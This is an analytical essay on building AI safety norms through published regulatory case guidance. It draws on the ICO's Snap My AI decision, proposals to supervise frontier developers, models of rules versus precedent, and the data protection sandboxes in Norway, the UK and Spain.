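# Building shared AI safety norms through published case-by-case regulatory guidance

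## What published case guidance is and why it is proposed for AI

Published case guidance is a regulator's reasoning about one firm's system, incident or question, which the regulator makes public so that other firms can use it. A regulator that wants an industry to behave better can usually either write a general rule, which requires already knowing what good behaviour looks like, or deal with firms one at a time, in which case only the firm and the officials involved learn from it. Publishing the reasoning from single cases can have part of the effect of a general rule before anyone knows enough to write one. This makes it attractive for artificial intelligence, where systems change within months and people still disagree about what adequate safety practice is.

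The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), handled a case of this kind in 2023 and 2024. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, had launched My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT models, to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all UK users on 19 April. UK law requires a firm to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Snap dated its first DPIA three days before the February launch. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), officials first asked informally to see the assessment, and Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO had to issue a formal notice and correspond with Snap for more than two weeks to get unredacted copies of the four versions that existed by then.

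In October 2023 the ICO told Snap that it provisionally considered all four versions of its assessment inadequate. It proposed to order the company to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had produced a better one. Snap sent a fifth version in November, and the ICO accepted it and did not issue the order. The law lists four things that an assessment must contain, and the Commissioner addressed each in turn when giving reasons.

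| What the law requires | The ICO's provisional criticism of versions one to four | What satisfied the ICO in version five |
|---|---|---|
| A systematic description of the processing | Did not explain how Snap used personal data and GPT to show advertisements | A much more detailed breakdown of the steps behind each response, with user statistics |
| Necessity and proportionality | Did not assess how generative AI changed the data that Snap processed | A comparison with Snap's existing processing, including the effect on how much sensitive data users share |
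| Risks to users | Neglected marketing aimed at 13 to 17-year-olds, large-scale use of sensitive data, and users' grasp of a new technology | A structured assessment that considered 13 to 17-year-olds specifically |
| Measures against those risks | Offered no measures for the "compounded" risks to teenagers, and did not explain why Snap had removed a warning against sharing confidential information | General and child-specific measures, with an account of how far each would reduce the risk |

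In May 2024 the ICO (2024) announced that Snap's assessment now complied with the law, and Stephen Almond, an executive director, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry". From that statement alone, a developer could have learned that the regulator cared about chatbots, but little about how the fifth version of the assessment differed from the fourth. The ICO published its reasons on 19 June, the date given on its *Other decisions* (2024) page, and any developer could then look up the difference.

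Practising lawyers treated the case as general advice, as the title of Boardman's *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* shows. Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, a law firm's note, points out that the fourth version of Snap's assessment contained a cursory table of risks and did not explain how Snap had arrived at the likelihood or severity of harm. Any compliance officer could look for the same fault. None of this proves that another developer rewrote its own assessment.

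Publication also let outsiders check the regulator. All four early versions rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high", which legally required Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap replied that it had meant "medium" and that its staff had unknowingly copied the mistake from one version to the next. The Commissioner accepted this explanation, partly because of a signed witness statement, but remarked that a process Snap described as rigorous had repeated an important error four times. Some readers may find that decision generous, but they could not have judged it without the published reasons.

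Other firms can draw only limited guidance from the case. The Commissioner ruled only on Snap's compliance with two articles of data protection law, as of 22 November 2023. His criticisms of the first four versions of Snap's risk assessment never became final findings. The ICO blacked out most of the user numbers and some details of the filters that screen My AI's answers. It judged the quality of the risk assessment, not whether the chatbot was safe for teenagers.

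### Rules, orders and guidance

The vocabulary for these choices comes mostly from American administrative law. In rulemaking, an agency makes general, binding rules for the future, in the United States usually after public notice and comment. In adjudication, an agency applies the law to a particular party and issues an order. *A Change of Policy* (Phillips, 2021) distinguishes the two by time, with rules setting policy for future conduct and orders applying policy to past conduct. It also shows how an order can set policy for future cases, as a rule does, using the classroom example of a ban on vehicles in the park. An agency enforcing the ban might decide only that one object is a vehicle. It might also use that case to announce a test with several factors and explain that it will apply the test from then on.

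A guidance document is weaker than either because it has no legal force of its own. An agency uses it to state how it reads the law or how it will use its discretion. The ICO relied on its own guidance throughout the Snap decision, and the Commissioner said explicitly that the guidance does not bind anyone but indicates how he interprets the law.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may make new policy through an individual order. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. They had committed no fraud and broken no existing rule, but the Commission refused to let them profit. The Court upheld the refusal, saying that the choice between a general rule and an individual order "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the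 administrative agency". It wanted agencies to use rules "as much as possible", but accepted that an agency may meet a problem it could not have foreseen, have too little experience to turn a tentative judgement into a rule, or face problems too varied for any rule to cover. The order's effect on past conduct did not necessarily make it invalid, but the harm of that effect had to be weighed against the harm of a result contrary to the statute. Later courts have followed the holding, though Lawson and Postell (2024) consider its foundations flimsy.

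The remark about too little experience applies fairly well to most AI regulators. The documents they can publish in the meantime vary widely in legal force.

Advice that the regulator publishes without identifying the firms is at the weak end. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works near this end. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* records that the FCA reaffirmed in June 2026 that it would supervise AI under its existing frameworks and write no AI-specific rules. In October it instead published examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws these examples from supervisory work, contact with industry and the regulator's own AI testing programmes. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) includes among the risks that financial firms come to depend too heavily on the companies that supply their AI.

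The FCA's examples are not formally binding. According to a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), firms still wanted them because, although they liked the absence of new rules, they struggled to work out how the existing ones applied to untested uses of AI. The note advises firms to compare their own uses with the examples and have evidence ready that they meet the FCA's expectations. Lawyers in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expected the FCA to follow with enforcement action over failings it had detected at more than 200 companies.

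Documents about an identified firm that contain no legal finding against it are somewhat firmer. An example is the exit report from a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator works with selected firms on real projects for a limited time. The Snap decision is firmer still because it is a formal legal conclusion about a named company, although it did not lead to an order. A consent order, which a firm accepts to settle a case, usually without admitting liability, binds that firm. A contested order like the one in *Chenery* is also binding, and the agency can then treat its reasoning as precedent, a reason to decide later cases the same way.

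A decision's legal force is a poor guide to how much other firms can learn from it. They can learn far more from the Snap decision, which did not bind Snap, than from a binding consent order that sets out little more than the terms of a settlement.

### The argument for supervising frontier developers

The ICO and the FCA applied their existing powers to AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills proposes a new regime for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The regime would be based on bank supervision.

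Supervision in his sense combines access to information with discretion over how to respond. Officials can read a company's internal documents and risk assessments, observe its meetings and interview employees at any level, all without opening an investigation first. They can then offer informal guidance, demand changes, delay a launch or take formal enforcement action. In the Snap case, the ICO had plenty of discretion but lacked standing access, so it spent weeks extracting documents that a bank supervisor would routinely expect to see.

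Wills prefers supervision to detailed rules mainly because AI changes so fast that rules written for today's systems would soon be outdated or irrelevant. He also considered many of the most serious risks speculative when he wrote, so strict rules might hold back useful technology without any benefit. Supervisors could monitor developers, build expertise, and tighten oversight if evidence of danger appeared. They would learn about a company's unannounced capabilities and its internal use of its own AI tools. The law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) share part of this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models and uses.

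*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the essay, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to meet because it requires ruling out every alternative, and his precedents do not do that. Aviation, nuclear power and drug safety all have supervisors, but they also have extensive fixed rules. They are therefore decent evidence that supervision helps in technical industries, but much weaker evidence that rules alone could not achieve the objective.

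He concedes a good deal on the other side:

- Wide discretion sits uneasily with the rule of law and can produce arbitrary or biased decisions.
- Supervisors may grow deferential to the industry, especially when companies can pay far higher salaries.
- Companies may not know what they have to do to comply.
- Overzealous officials could block useful innovations, and their remit could creep outwards.
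- An agency that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers.

Wills thinks careful design and good hiring can contain these problems, though in his short essay he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. He would also have supervisors start gently. Before delaying any deployment or revoking any licence, they could help spread safety practices among developers, which would raise the minimum standard of safety for all of them.

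### Passing lessons on in private and in public

A supervisor who sees a sound method for testing models at one company can recommend it to the next in a meeting, without publishing anything. Wills's proposal would spread good practice entirely in this way. The private route has advantages with frontier developers. His article gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. One official could talk to all four in a week, and could discuss a weakness that nobody has yet fixed without having to prepare a version that would be safe for attackers to read.

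While so few companies are at the frontier, the argument for publishing reasons must rest on what a written public record makes possible, rather than on reaching more developers. A company advised in a private meeting cannot tell whether its rival received the same advice, and has no record to cite if officials treat it more harshly. Courts and legislatures cannot examine the supervisor's reasoning. Developers in other countries and start-ups that are still two years from the frontier do not hear the advice. When the official changes jobs, much of what was learned may be lost.

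Publishing reasons therefore helps with two of the drawbacks that Wills concedes. Companies learn more about how to comply, and arbitrary decisions become easier to spot. The effect on capture is less certain. Outsiders could question the ICO's acceptance of Snap's clerical error only because the Commissioner described it candidly, and an official who had grown too close to a company might not do so. Publication clearly increases the security risk.

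Publishing case guidance may also make companies less forthcoming. Wills argues, in part, that a developer has reason to be open with its supervisor because openness can earn it lighter oversight. But a developer that expects to see its mistakes published has a reason to say less. An agency can reduce this problem by pooling lessons from many firms, as the FCA did, though pooled examples lose much of the detail that made the Snap decision useful.

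### Conditions for the idea to work

Whether single cases can build norms for a whole industry depends first on how much other companies can learn from them. Snap's case was unusually informative because the ICO had rejected one version of a document and accepted another, and could explain the difference. There is no such comparison when a company gets everything right the first time, and a problem peculiar to one product gives other companies little to copy.

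The regulator must then be able to disclose its reasons as well as the outcome. The Snap decision remained useful despite its redactions because the reasons concerned what a risk assessment should contain. If a decision depended on how users could defeat a model's safeguards, similar redactions might remove everything others could learn from it.

Other firms also have to respond. Someone at each firm must read the document, recognise the firm's situation in it and persuade colleagues to spend money on a change that no one has ordered.

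If companies do respond to the guidance, it matters whether the norm is good and whether the regulator has the right to set it this way. TheCityUK, a financial industry body, found its members divided in its *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*. Some saw value in non-binding examples of how existing rules apply to AI, while others insisted that any clarification must not become de facto rules. Companies will also want similar cases to be decided alike, whichever official or agency handles them.

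Someone also has to keep the norm current. The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, which summarises 54 responses to a discussion paper on AI, includes the suggestion that regulators maintain "live" guidance with examples of best practice that they update periodically. A decision on a single case is not updated in this way. The Snap decision records what satisfied the ICO about one chatbot in November 2023, and a developer can learn whether that would still be enough only from a later decision or new guidance.

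## When individual cases are a cheaper source of norms than general rules

A speed limit of 40 miles an hour and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed have the same purpose. Lawmakers set the limit once, before anyone drives, whereas each driver has to judge what speed is reasonable, and a court judges it again if there is an accident. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of command a rule and the second a standard, and compares their costs.

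Rules usually cost more to create than standards, because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, but standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who later judge what they did. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the command will apply. If it will apply thousands of times, the advance study costs very little per use. If it will apply five times, it is probably cheaper to wait and look at the five cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply beforehand what that is. A standard whose content is settled only after they act gives them less guidance.

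The law in the Snap case consisted largely of standards, such as necessity and proportionality, and the ICO worked out what they meant for a generative chatbot only after Snap had launched one. The published case works much like a rule for the next developer if its product is similar enough.

### A worked example

The following figures extend Kaplow's comparison to published cases. They are invented for illustration and are not based on what real programmes cost. The units are arbitrary, and the figures combine costs to the regulator and to firms.

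Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 10 each time someone applies it, while a case that the regulator handles without publishing anything costs 60. After n uses, the rule has cost 1,000 + 10n and the unpublished cases have cost 60n. These totals are equal at n = 20, and the rule is cheaper after that.

If the regulator publishes its reasoning from the first case, at an extra cost of 20, each later case costs 20 if the precedent fits and 60 if it doesn't. With a 0.7 probability of fit, the average later case costs 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32. The first case costs 80 and each of the others 32, so n cases cost 48 + 32n. Setting that equal to the rule's cost of 1,000 + 10n gives 22n = 952, so the rule now becomes cheaper only after about 43 cases. Publication lowers the expected total by the second case, from 120 to 112.

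The break-even point depends heavily on the probability of fit, p. The average later case costs 60 − 40p, and the rule becomes cheaper after (980 − 40p) / (50 − 40p) uses.

| Probability that the precedent fits | Average cost of a later case | Uses after which the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | about 20 |
| 0.3 | 48 | about 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 32 | about 43 |
| 0.9 | 24 | about 67 |
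| 1 | 20 | 94 |

A regulator might try to raise p by wording its reasons more broadly. *Scope and precedent* (Clark, 2015) models the same choice for the US Supreme Court, where a vaguer ruling controls more later cases than a precise one but leaves their outcomes less certain. In the example, vaguer wording would make the precedent more expensive to use, because firms would need more advice to interpret it. If broad wording raised p from 0.7 to 0.9 but also raised the cost of a fitting case from 20 to 35, the average later case would cost 37.5 instead of 32, so the regulator would do better to keep its wording specific.

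Cases have an advantage over rules at the frontier of AI because there are few developers, so the same question comes up less often. Suppose that four developers each bring three models a year to the regulator, and that every model raises the same question. A rule would become cheaper than unpublished cases after 20 months, but it would take more than three and a half years to become cheaper than published ones. If new technology made the rule useless after 30 uses, it would have cost 1,300, compared with 1,008 for 30 cases with the first one published. Precedents also become outdated, but a new one costs 80, compared with 1,000 for a new rule.

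The same arithmetic seems to favour a rule for the FCA, which supervises a very large number of firms and has declined to write AI-specific rules. If 200 firms each raised one question, the rule would cost 3,000 and the cases 6,448, even with publication. But the example assumes that a rule always fits, and real rules catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. If the rule also fitted only 70% of the time, and the remaining uses cost 60 each, it would take 136 uses to become cheaper than published cases. At 60% it would take 476. Financial firms use AI in varied ways, which may justify the FCA's choice, though only if examples cope with that variety better than a rule would.

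Adding up everyone's costs also hides an incentive problem. The regulator pays the 20 for publication, but much of the saving goes to other firms, so an agency that considers only its own budget may publish less than it should.

### How far a precedent reaches

A fixed probability of fit is a crude assumption, since a decision about one chatbot should be more useful for next month's version of it than for a system that runs a company's accounts. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, model how a precedent becomes less useful as new cases differ more from the one decided. They write about courts, but most of the set-up also applies to a regulator and the firms that read its decisions.

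In Callander and Clark's model, a higher court hears a few cases and discovers the correct answer in each. Lower courts handle the rest. They can see the facts of a case but have to infer the answer from the higher court's precedents. The running example is police searches. Each search has a position on a horizontal line according to its facts, with similar searches close together, and a height that represents how legally acceptable it is. Courts should permit searches with a height above zero and exclude those below it. A lower court knows the position of every search it hears, but knows the height only where the higher court has already heard a case.

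The heights follow a Brownian path, which is a jagged random line. Over a distance d, the height changes by μd on average, with variance σ²d, where μ is the drift. The drift represents the predictable part of the law, such as a general tendency for searches further along the line to be harder to justify, and the random part allows for surprises and exceptions. Neighbouring cases usually have similar answers, but the similarity weakens with distance.

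Beyond the last precedent, the variance of a lower court's estimate is therefore σ²d, which grows without limit. Between two precedents at a and b it is smaller, because the path has to pass through both known points. At position x it is

σ²(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

Between two precedents, the variance is zero at either precedent and largest halfway between them. With σ² = 1 and precedents at 0 and 4, the variance at the midpoint is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. At position 6, which is also two units from the nearest precedent, the variance is 2, and at position 8 it is 4.

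How a judge should reason also depends on where the new case falls. Between two precedents, the best estimate lies on the straight line joining them, so the judge can ignore every other case and even the drift. Callander and Clark take this as a justification for the old legal practice of reasoning by analogy. Beyond the last precedent, there is no case on the far side to compare with, so the judge has to extrapolate from the nearest one, using a theory of how answers change as the facts do.

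For AI, position can stand for a model's capability and height for how acceptable its release would be with the usual safeguards. A model more capable than any the regulator has examined is therefore beyond the last precedent. Suppose the regulator found heights of 2 at position 0 and 1 at position 4, and the drift is −0.25 per unit of position. A developer at position 2, midway between them, should expect a height of 1.5, with about a 7% chance that release is unacceptable. A developer at position 6 should expect 0.5, with a 36% chance. Both estimates are above zero, so in the formal model both developers should go ahead.

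That advice assumes, as Callander and Clark do, that wrongly permitting something is as bad as wrongly excluding it when the true heights are equally far from zero. Many people would reject that assumption for a system that could do serious damage. If unacceptable releases weigh more than about 2.4 times as heavily as acceptable ones, the developer at position 6 should hold back. For a developer at the midpoint, the weight would have to exceed 50 to justify holding back. So precedents that are good enough for a company following the frontier can be a poor reason for the leader to proceed.

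The leading developer is probably in a worse position than the model implies. Courts in the model know both the drift and σ², but nobody has an agreed measure of how quickly danger rises with an AI system's capability. A single line may also be too simple, because a system that works unsupervised for days might differ from earlier chatbots in ways that one scale doesn't capture. Published cases about today's most capable systems should mostly help developers that reach the same capability later, when the regulator has already examined something more capable.

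Callander and Clark also work out which cases the higher court should hear. Suppose that the precedents at positions 0 and 4 have heights of 1 and −3. The line between them crosses zero at position 1, so a lower court deciding a case there is as likely to be wrong as right. The height is most uncertain at the midpoint, position 2, but a lower court can be more confident there that the right answer is to exclude. The higher court does best to hear a case strictly between positions 1 and 2. It wants to prevent mistakes that are both likely and serious, and its ruling will also improve decisions about nearby cases.

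When the court goes beyond a precedent that permitted something, it should choose a case that it expects to prohibit. Later cases can then fall between one that was permitted and one that was prohibited. The Snap decision is useful in this way because it covers both a rejected version and an accepted one. A regulator that published only approvals would give developers examples of what is enough but none of what is too little. At the frontier, a regulator has fewer cases to choose from than the court does, because it cannot examine a system that nobody has built. A supervisor with access to unreleased models, as Wills proposes, could look somewhat further ahead than one that waits for launches.

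Cases also become harder to use as they pile up. Callander and Clark measure the complexity of legal doctrine by the number of points at which the right judgment switches between permit and exclude. In their model, a new case can increase that number but never reduce it. A case between two precedents that both permit usually leaves the number unchanged, but occasionally the court finds an unexpected reason to exclude, and lower courts then have to remember an exception with a boundary on each side. For a regulator, the cost of 20 for using a precedent may therefore rise over time, which is a reason to eventually consolidate the cases into a rule.

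The model fits a group of officials better than companies, because it assumes that all courts want the same thing and apply precedents as honestly as they can. A developer planning to launch next week has a reason to judge its product more similar to an approved one than it really is. Someone has to check that judgment, which also costs money.

### Learning too much from one case

Lawyers have long thought that real disputes produce better law, because a judge can see how a principle affects actual people. Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), suspects that real disputes often distort the law more than they improve it.

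Schauer argues that because a norm covers many future situations, whoever makes it has to imagine them. A judge has one vivid case at hand, and people tend to estimate how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The judge also has to settle that case satisfactorily, which narrows attention further. The resulting norm may suit the parties but serve everyone else badly. Schauer points out that the problem arises even when a court merely gives a reason that others will take seriously, because a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. His objection therefore applies to published case guidance even when it binds nobody.

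*The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) illustrates the danger with *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over an advertisement by civil rights leaders and won $500,000. The advertisement's factual errors were mostly trivial, and it was doubtful that they had harmed his reputation at all. The Court adopted a rule that makes it extremely hard for any public official to win a libel case. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the Court would almost certainly have written a different rule for a more typical plaintiff, such as a local official whom a newspaper had accused of financial wrongdoing. They acknowledge that the rule may still be a good one.

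This error cannot occur in Callander and Clark's model, because its lower courts know exactly how uncertain they should be. Schauer's judges and their readers treat distant cases as if they were near. In the cost example, publication cuts the cost of each later case from 60 to 32, a saving of 28. If one later case in ten wrongly followed the precedent, an average cost of 280 per mistake would cancel those savings. A mistake with frontier AI could cost far more, so a regulator should worry at least as much about firms that follow an unsuitable precedent as about firms that ignore a suitable one.

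Schauer doubts the claim, made by defenders of the common law, that later cases will correct the mistakes, partly because of which disputes get to court. If a rule gives the right result 99 times out of 100, judges who see only the hundredth case may think it is a bad rule and change it. A clear but mistaken precedent also discourages the lawsuits that could overturn it, because the side it harms expects to lose.

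A supervisor can examine ordinary firms that have not complained or caused trouble, and it can reopen a question without waiting for a lawsuit. It loses much of this advantage if it takes up cases mainly after scandals.

The more serious reply to Schauer is that people who write general rules also reason from striking examples. American legislators have named many laws after individual victims. Schauer and Zeckhauser discuss Megan's Law, on released sex offenders, and the Brady Law, a federal gun control statute. The Brady Law is named after President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill the president. Gun control, however, mostly concerns professional criminals and domestic violence. Rachlinski, responding to Schauer in the same journal, cites a clearer example. In 2005 Congress passed a statute that let the parents of one woman, Theresa Schiavo, sue in federal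 court over the withdrawal of her treatment, and specified that it set no precedent for future legislation.

Schauer accepts that legislatures and agencies can make the same mistake, but denies that they have to. He and Zeckhauser conclude that the distortion almost always affects policy made through litigation and only sometimes, though increasingly, affects rulemaking. They do not say which is better overall. *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply by Sherwin, accepts the risks Schauer describes but suggests that he may judge the common law too harshly, at least in its more traditional form.

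The argument for relying on individual cases seems stronger for frontier AI than for libel or gun crime. Someone writing a libel rule could survey thousands of ordinary disputes, but someone writing a rule for the most capable AI models has only a few developers to study, and might end up relying on a couple of famous incidents and a lot of speculation. A properly investigated case may be a better guide than that, even if it is unrepresentative. A regulator could still generalise from it carelessly, but can lower that risk by deciding several dissimilar cases before announcing any general test.

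A correctly decided case can also mislead readers. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe how a large verdict against McDonald's over hot coffee became famous, while restaurants were unlikely to hear about similar claims that courts dismissed or the billions of hot drinks that hurt nobody. They suspect that coffee became cooler across America as a result, though they offer no measurements. Publishing the reasons for a decision helps because firms can see which facts mattered. Publishing some routine cases in which the regulator looked closely and found nothing wrong would also help.

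### Starting with principles and adding rules

A regulator can shift between cases and rules over time. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues propose that governments first require frontier AI developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' own capacity. Over time the requirements would probably become more like rules.

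A principle in this sense is much like Kaplow's standard. One example in the chapter is that AI systems should be "safe and secure". A highly specific rule would instead require developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers. Compliance would be easy to check, but the rule would tie the industry to one technique and could soon be out of date. Schuett and colleagues also warn that specific rules can lead to box-ticking, though they concede that principles cost more to enforce and leave developers less certain of what to do.

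They base the recommendation on seven assumptions, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable for anyone who disputes them:

- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and those risks are changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are at an early stage.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
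- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Most of these fit the cost comparison. Fast-changing risks and immature practices shorten the life of a rule, so its cost is spread over fewer uses. The assumption about regulators' relative skill is close to assuming that a case costs little compared with a rule. It is plausible, and Snap's assessment is a small example. The ICO could tell, without first writing a template for chatbots, that the fourth version of the assessment neglected teenagers. Judging whether tests would reveal a dangerous capability in a new model is much harder, and a regulator with limited expertise might do it badly.

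The assumption about uncertainty applies far more to the largest companies than to a start-up without a legal department. The remaining tension is between trusting developers to invent safety practices and distrusting their incentives. Schuett and colleagues address it through close oversight, so their proposal is only as good as the regulator's access and staff. Principles without that oversight would leave developers largely to judge themselves.

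Published cases could help a regulator move from a broad principle to a rule. Each decision shows what the principle means for one system, and over time the regulator learns which questions recur and which answers stay the same. That knowledge should make a rule cheaper to write. The cost example gives a rough idea of when to switch. A regulator that has already published a case should ignore what it has spent and count only future uses, each of which would save 22 under a rule. If a rule still costs 1,000 to write, it is worth writing only when the regulator expects more than about 45 further uses. If experience from cases has halved that cost, about 23 are enough.

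Whether individual cases work better than a general rule depends on the requirement. Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a scale, accept that some requirements could be rules from the start, and consider nine safety practices separately, including model evaluations, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI-generated material. A deadline for reporting a serious incident means nearly the same thing for every developer, so a regulator would learn little from deciding it case by case. Whether a developer has tested a new model thoroughly enough depends on what that model can do, so a rule written today would have to cover models the regulator has not yet seen.

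## How AI regulators choose cases and write them up

In Callander and Clark's model, the higher court hears the case from which the lower courts will learn most. Regulators that offer advice on AI have less choice, because they can only take up projects that somebody brings to them. Norway, the United Kingdom and Spain have each run an advice programme of this kind and published material from it.

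Norway's regulatory sandbox is the oldest of the three. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority runs it, giving a few organisations free guidance "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made". Paul and Åm (2025) count 16 projects between its start in 2021 and the end of 2024, most of them lasting three to six months (*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*).

The British programme, the AI and Digital Hub, was a one-year trial that began in April 2024. The ICO, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority ran it through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Hub answered questions from innovators whose products fell under at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports 30 applications, of which nine received a full answer and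 11 partial help.

Spain started its sandbox in April 2025 to prepare companies for the EU's AI Act. The Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets promoted or that controls a medical device. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), a statement from the Spanish agency that supervises AI, describes training and advice for 12 high-risk systems from Spanish companies.

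### Who applies and who gets in

The Norwegian authority could be selective at first. According to a 2023 evaluation that Paul and Åm cite, 25 projects applied in the first round and 21 in the second, and the authority took four each time. It looks for privacy-friendly innovation with some public value, from applicants based in Norway who would benefit from the sandbox and accept its terms on openness. Officials also ask whether others have the same problem. One official described the purpose as "helping many by helping one" and said a company whose questions concern only itself should get ordinary guidance instead.

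Officials also wanted a mix of finished and unfinished systems. The hospital trust Helse Bergen brought a ready-to-use tool for predicting readmissions, so the authority could examine its actual data flows. The Norwegian Police University College brought PrevBot, an early-stage system for detecting adults who groom children in online chatrooms. The authority could object to PrevBot before it had affected anyone. In 2024 the authority gave priority to generative AI, so that several projects would yield lessons about the same technology.

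Even so, nine of the 16 projects explicitly concerned public services or administration, and another four touched on them. Officials told Paul and Åm that they had not planned this emphasis. Large Norwegian public bodies can spare the staff and time that a sandbox project requires, but start-ups often can't. Private developers therefore have fewer close precedents to draw on in the reports than hospitals or ministries do.

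The British Hub required a product to use AI or digital technology, be innovative, offer some public benefit, and raise questions for at least two of the regulators. Most applicants were small or micro businesses, and most asked about AI. None of the conditions concerned how useful the answer would be to other firms, although the last one may have helped unintentionally, since neither regulator's own guidance is likely to answer a question that falls between the two. But the more areas of law a question combines, the fewer firms will face exactly that combination.

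Spain chose its 12 systems from 41 proposals and spread them over six sectors: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. That breadth suits a regulator planning to write general advice, but an average of two systems per sector makes it hard to tell a common problem from one specific to a single company.

All three programmes relied on volunteers, and a company that expects an unfavourable finding has good reason not to volunteer. Norwegian officials also turned away projects that were clearly illegal, and would not give Paul and Åm details of them. The published record therefore lacks the most clear-cut refusals, but it does include some harder cases that help show where the legal boundary lies. The authority concluded that the police college had no legal basis for processing live chatroom data to train PrevBot. It reached a similar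 conclusion about a tool that NAV, the national welfare administration, hoped to use to manage meetings with people on sick leave.

These programmes mostly attracted public bodies and small firms, so they provide little evidence about how a frontier developer would behave in one. But they show that a regulator can examine a large company's product through one of its customers, as Norway did with Microsoft's Copilot.

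### A university tries Copilot

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) wanted to know whether a public body could lawfully use M365 Copilot, which builds a large language model into Microsoft's office software. The university and the authority aimed to clarify what privacy law required of NTNU and other public organisations in the same position.

Paul and Åm report that the project began by mapping 15 typical administrative processes at the university. From these it chose three uses that other public bodies would recognise: gathering information for white papers, writing up meetings and handling cases by email. Fifteen members of the university then received full access to Copilot, which could read every internal document and email that they could.

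The trouble came mostly from Copilot's access to users' files and emails. Users carefully tidied their files beforehand, but they could not get consent from everyone who had written to them. If a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds, Copilot would have access to sensitive medical information. It could also create new sensitive information, for instance by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting.

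The authority recommended that an organisation spell out the privacy consequences of using Copilot, map the data it holds, and set clear limits on what staff use the tool for. NTNU decided against full deployment. Paul and Åm do not say how much the authority's advice contributed to that decision, and cost or quality could also have mattered.

The project is well suited to case guidance because it involves an ordinary kind of data and a standard product that thousands of other organisations can buy. The example of the student's email needs no special knowledge of Norwegian universities, and another public body could check its own mailboxes for the same problem in an afternoon. In the terms of the earlier cost example, the probability of fit is therefore high.

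Other projects produced legal conclusions that apply just as widely. Simplifai, whose tool sorts and archives public bodies' correspondence, asked about the legal basis for using it. The authority answered that a legal basis for archiving with AI does not automatically cover continually training the algorithm on the same material. That answer could be useful to any developer that improves its product with customers' data.

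### Partner and watchdog

This work required Norwegian officials to behave in unfamiliar ways. Their authority had a reputation for strictness and had banned the country's contact-tracing app in 2020. One official told Paul and Åm that staff used to keep their distance from people who asked for advice, but in the sandbox they looked for solutions with participants. In Britain, the DRCF quotes an internal reflection that similarly credits the Hub with helping staff see themselves as "enablers" as well as enforcers.

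Paul and Åm worry about the same agency enforcing privacy law and advising developers. In a project on a learning analytics tool for schools, the authority found there was not a sufficient legal basis for training the model on pupils' data. It then advised the developers to use a pending amendment to the Education Act to create one. In the NAV project, an official described approaching the ministry to get the law changed. The authority was treating the law it enforces as an obstacle to innovation.

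Their worry is reasonable, but the authority did tell both participants that existing law did not support what they wanted, and it published that conclusion. Pointing out that only the legislature can change that seems a legitimate part of explaining the conclusion. It would be much worse if officials softened a finding to preserve a good relationship. Paul and Åm also note that the need for trust may encourage officials to tone down legal concerns in public. They have no example of this, but an outsider who reads only the final report would have trouble spotting one.

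Officials complained more strongly about what happened after a project ended. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one said. At the time of the study, nobody seemed to have followed up the authority's clear recommendation on NAV's legal basis, which surprised officials given NAV's size and political influence. Another official thought the authority was unlikely to take enforcement action against a former participant, because it had so few resources for inspections.

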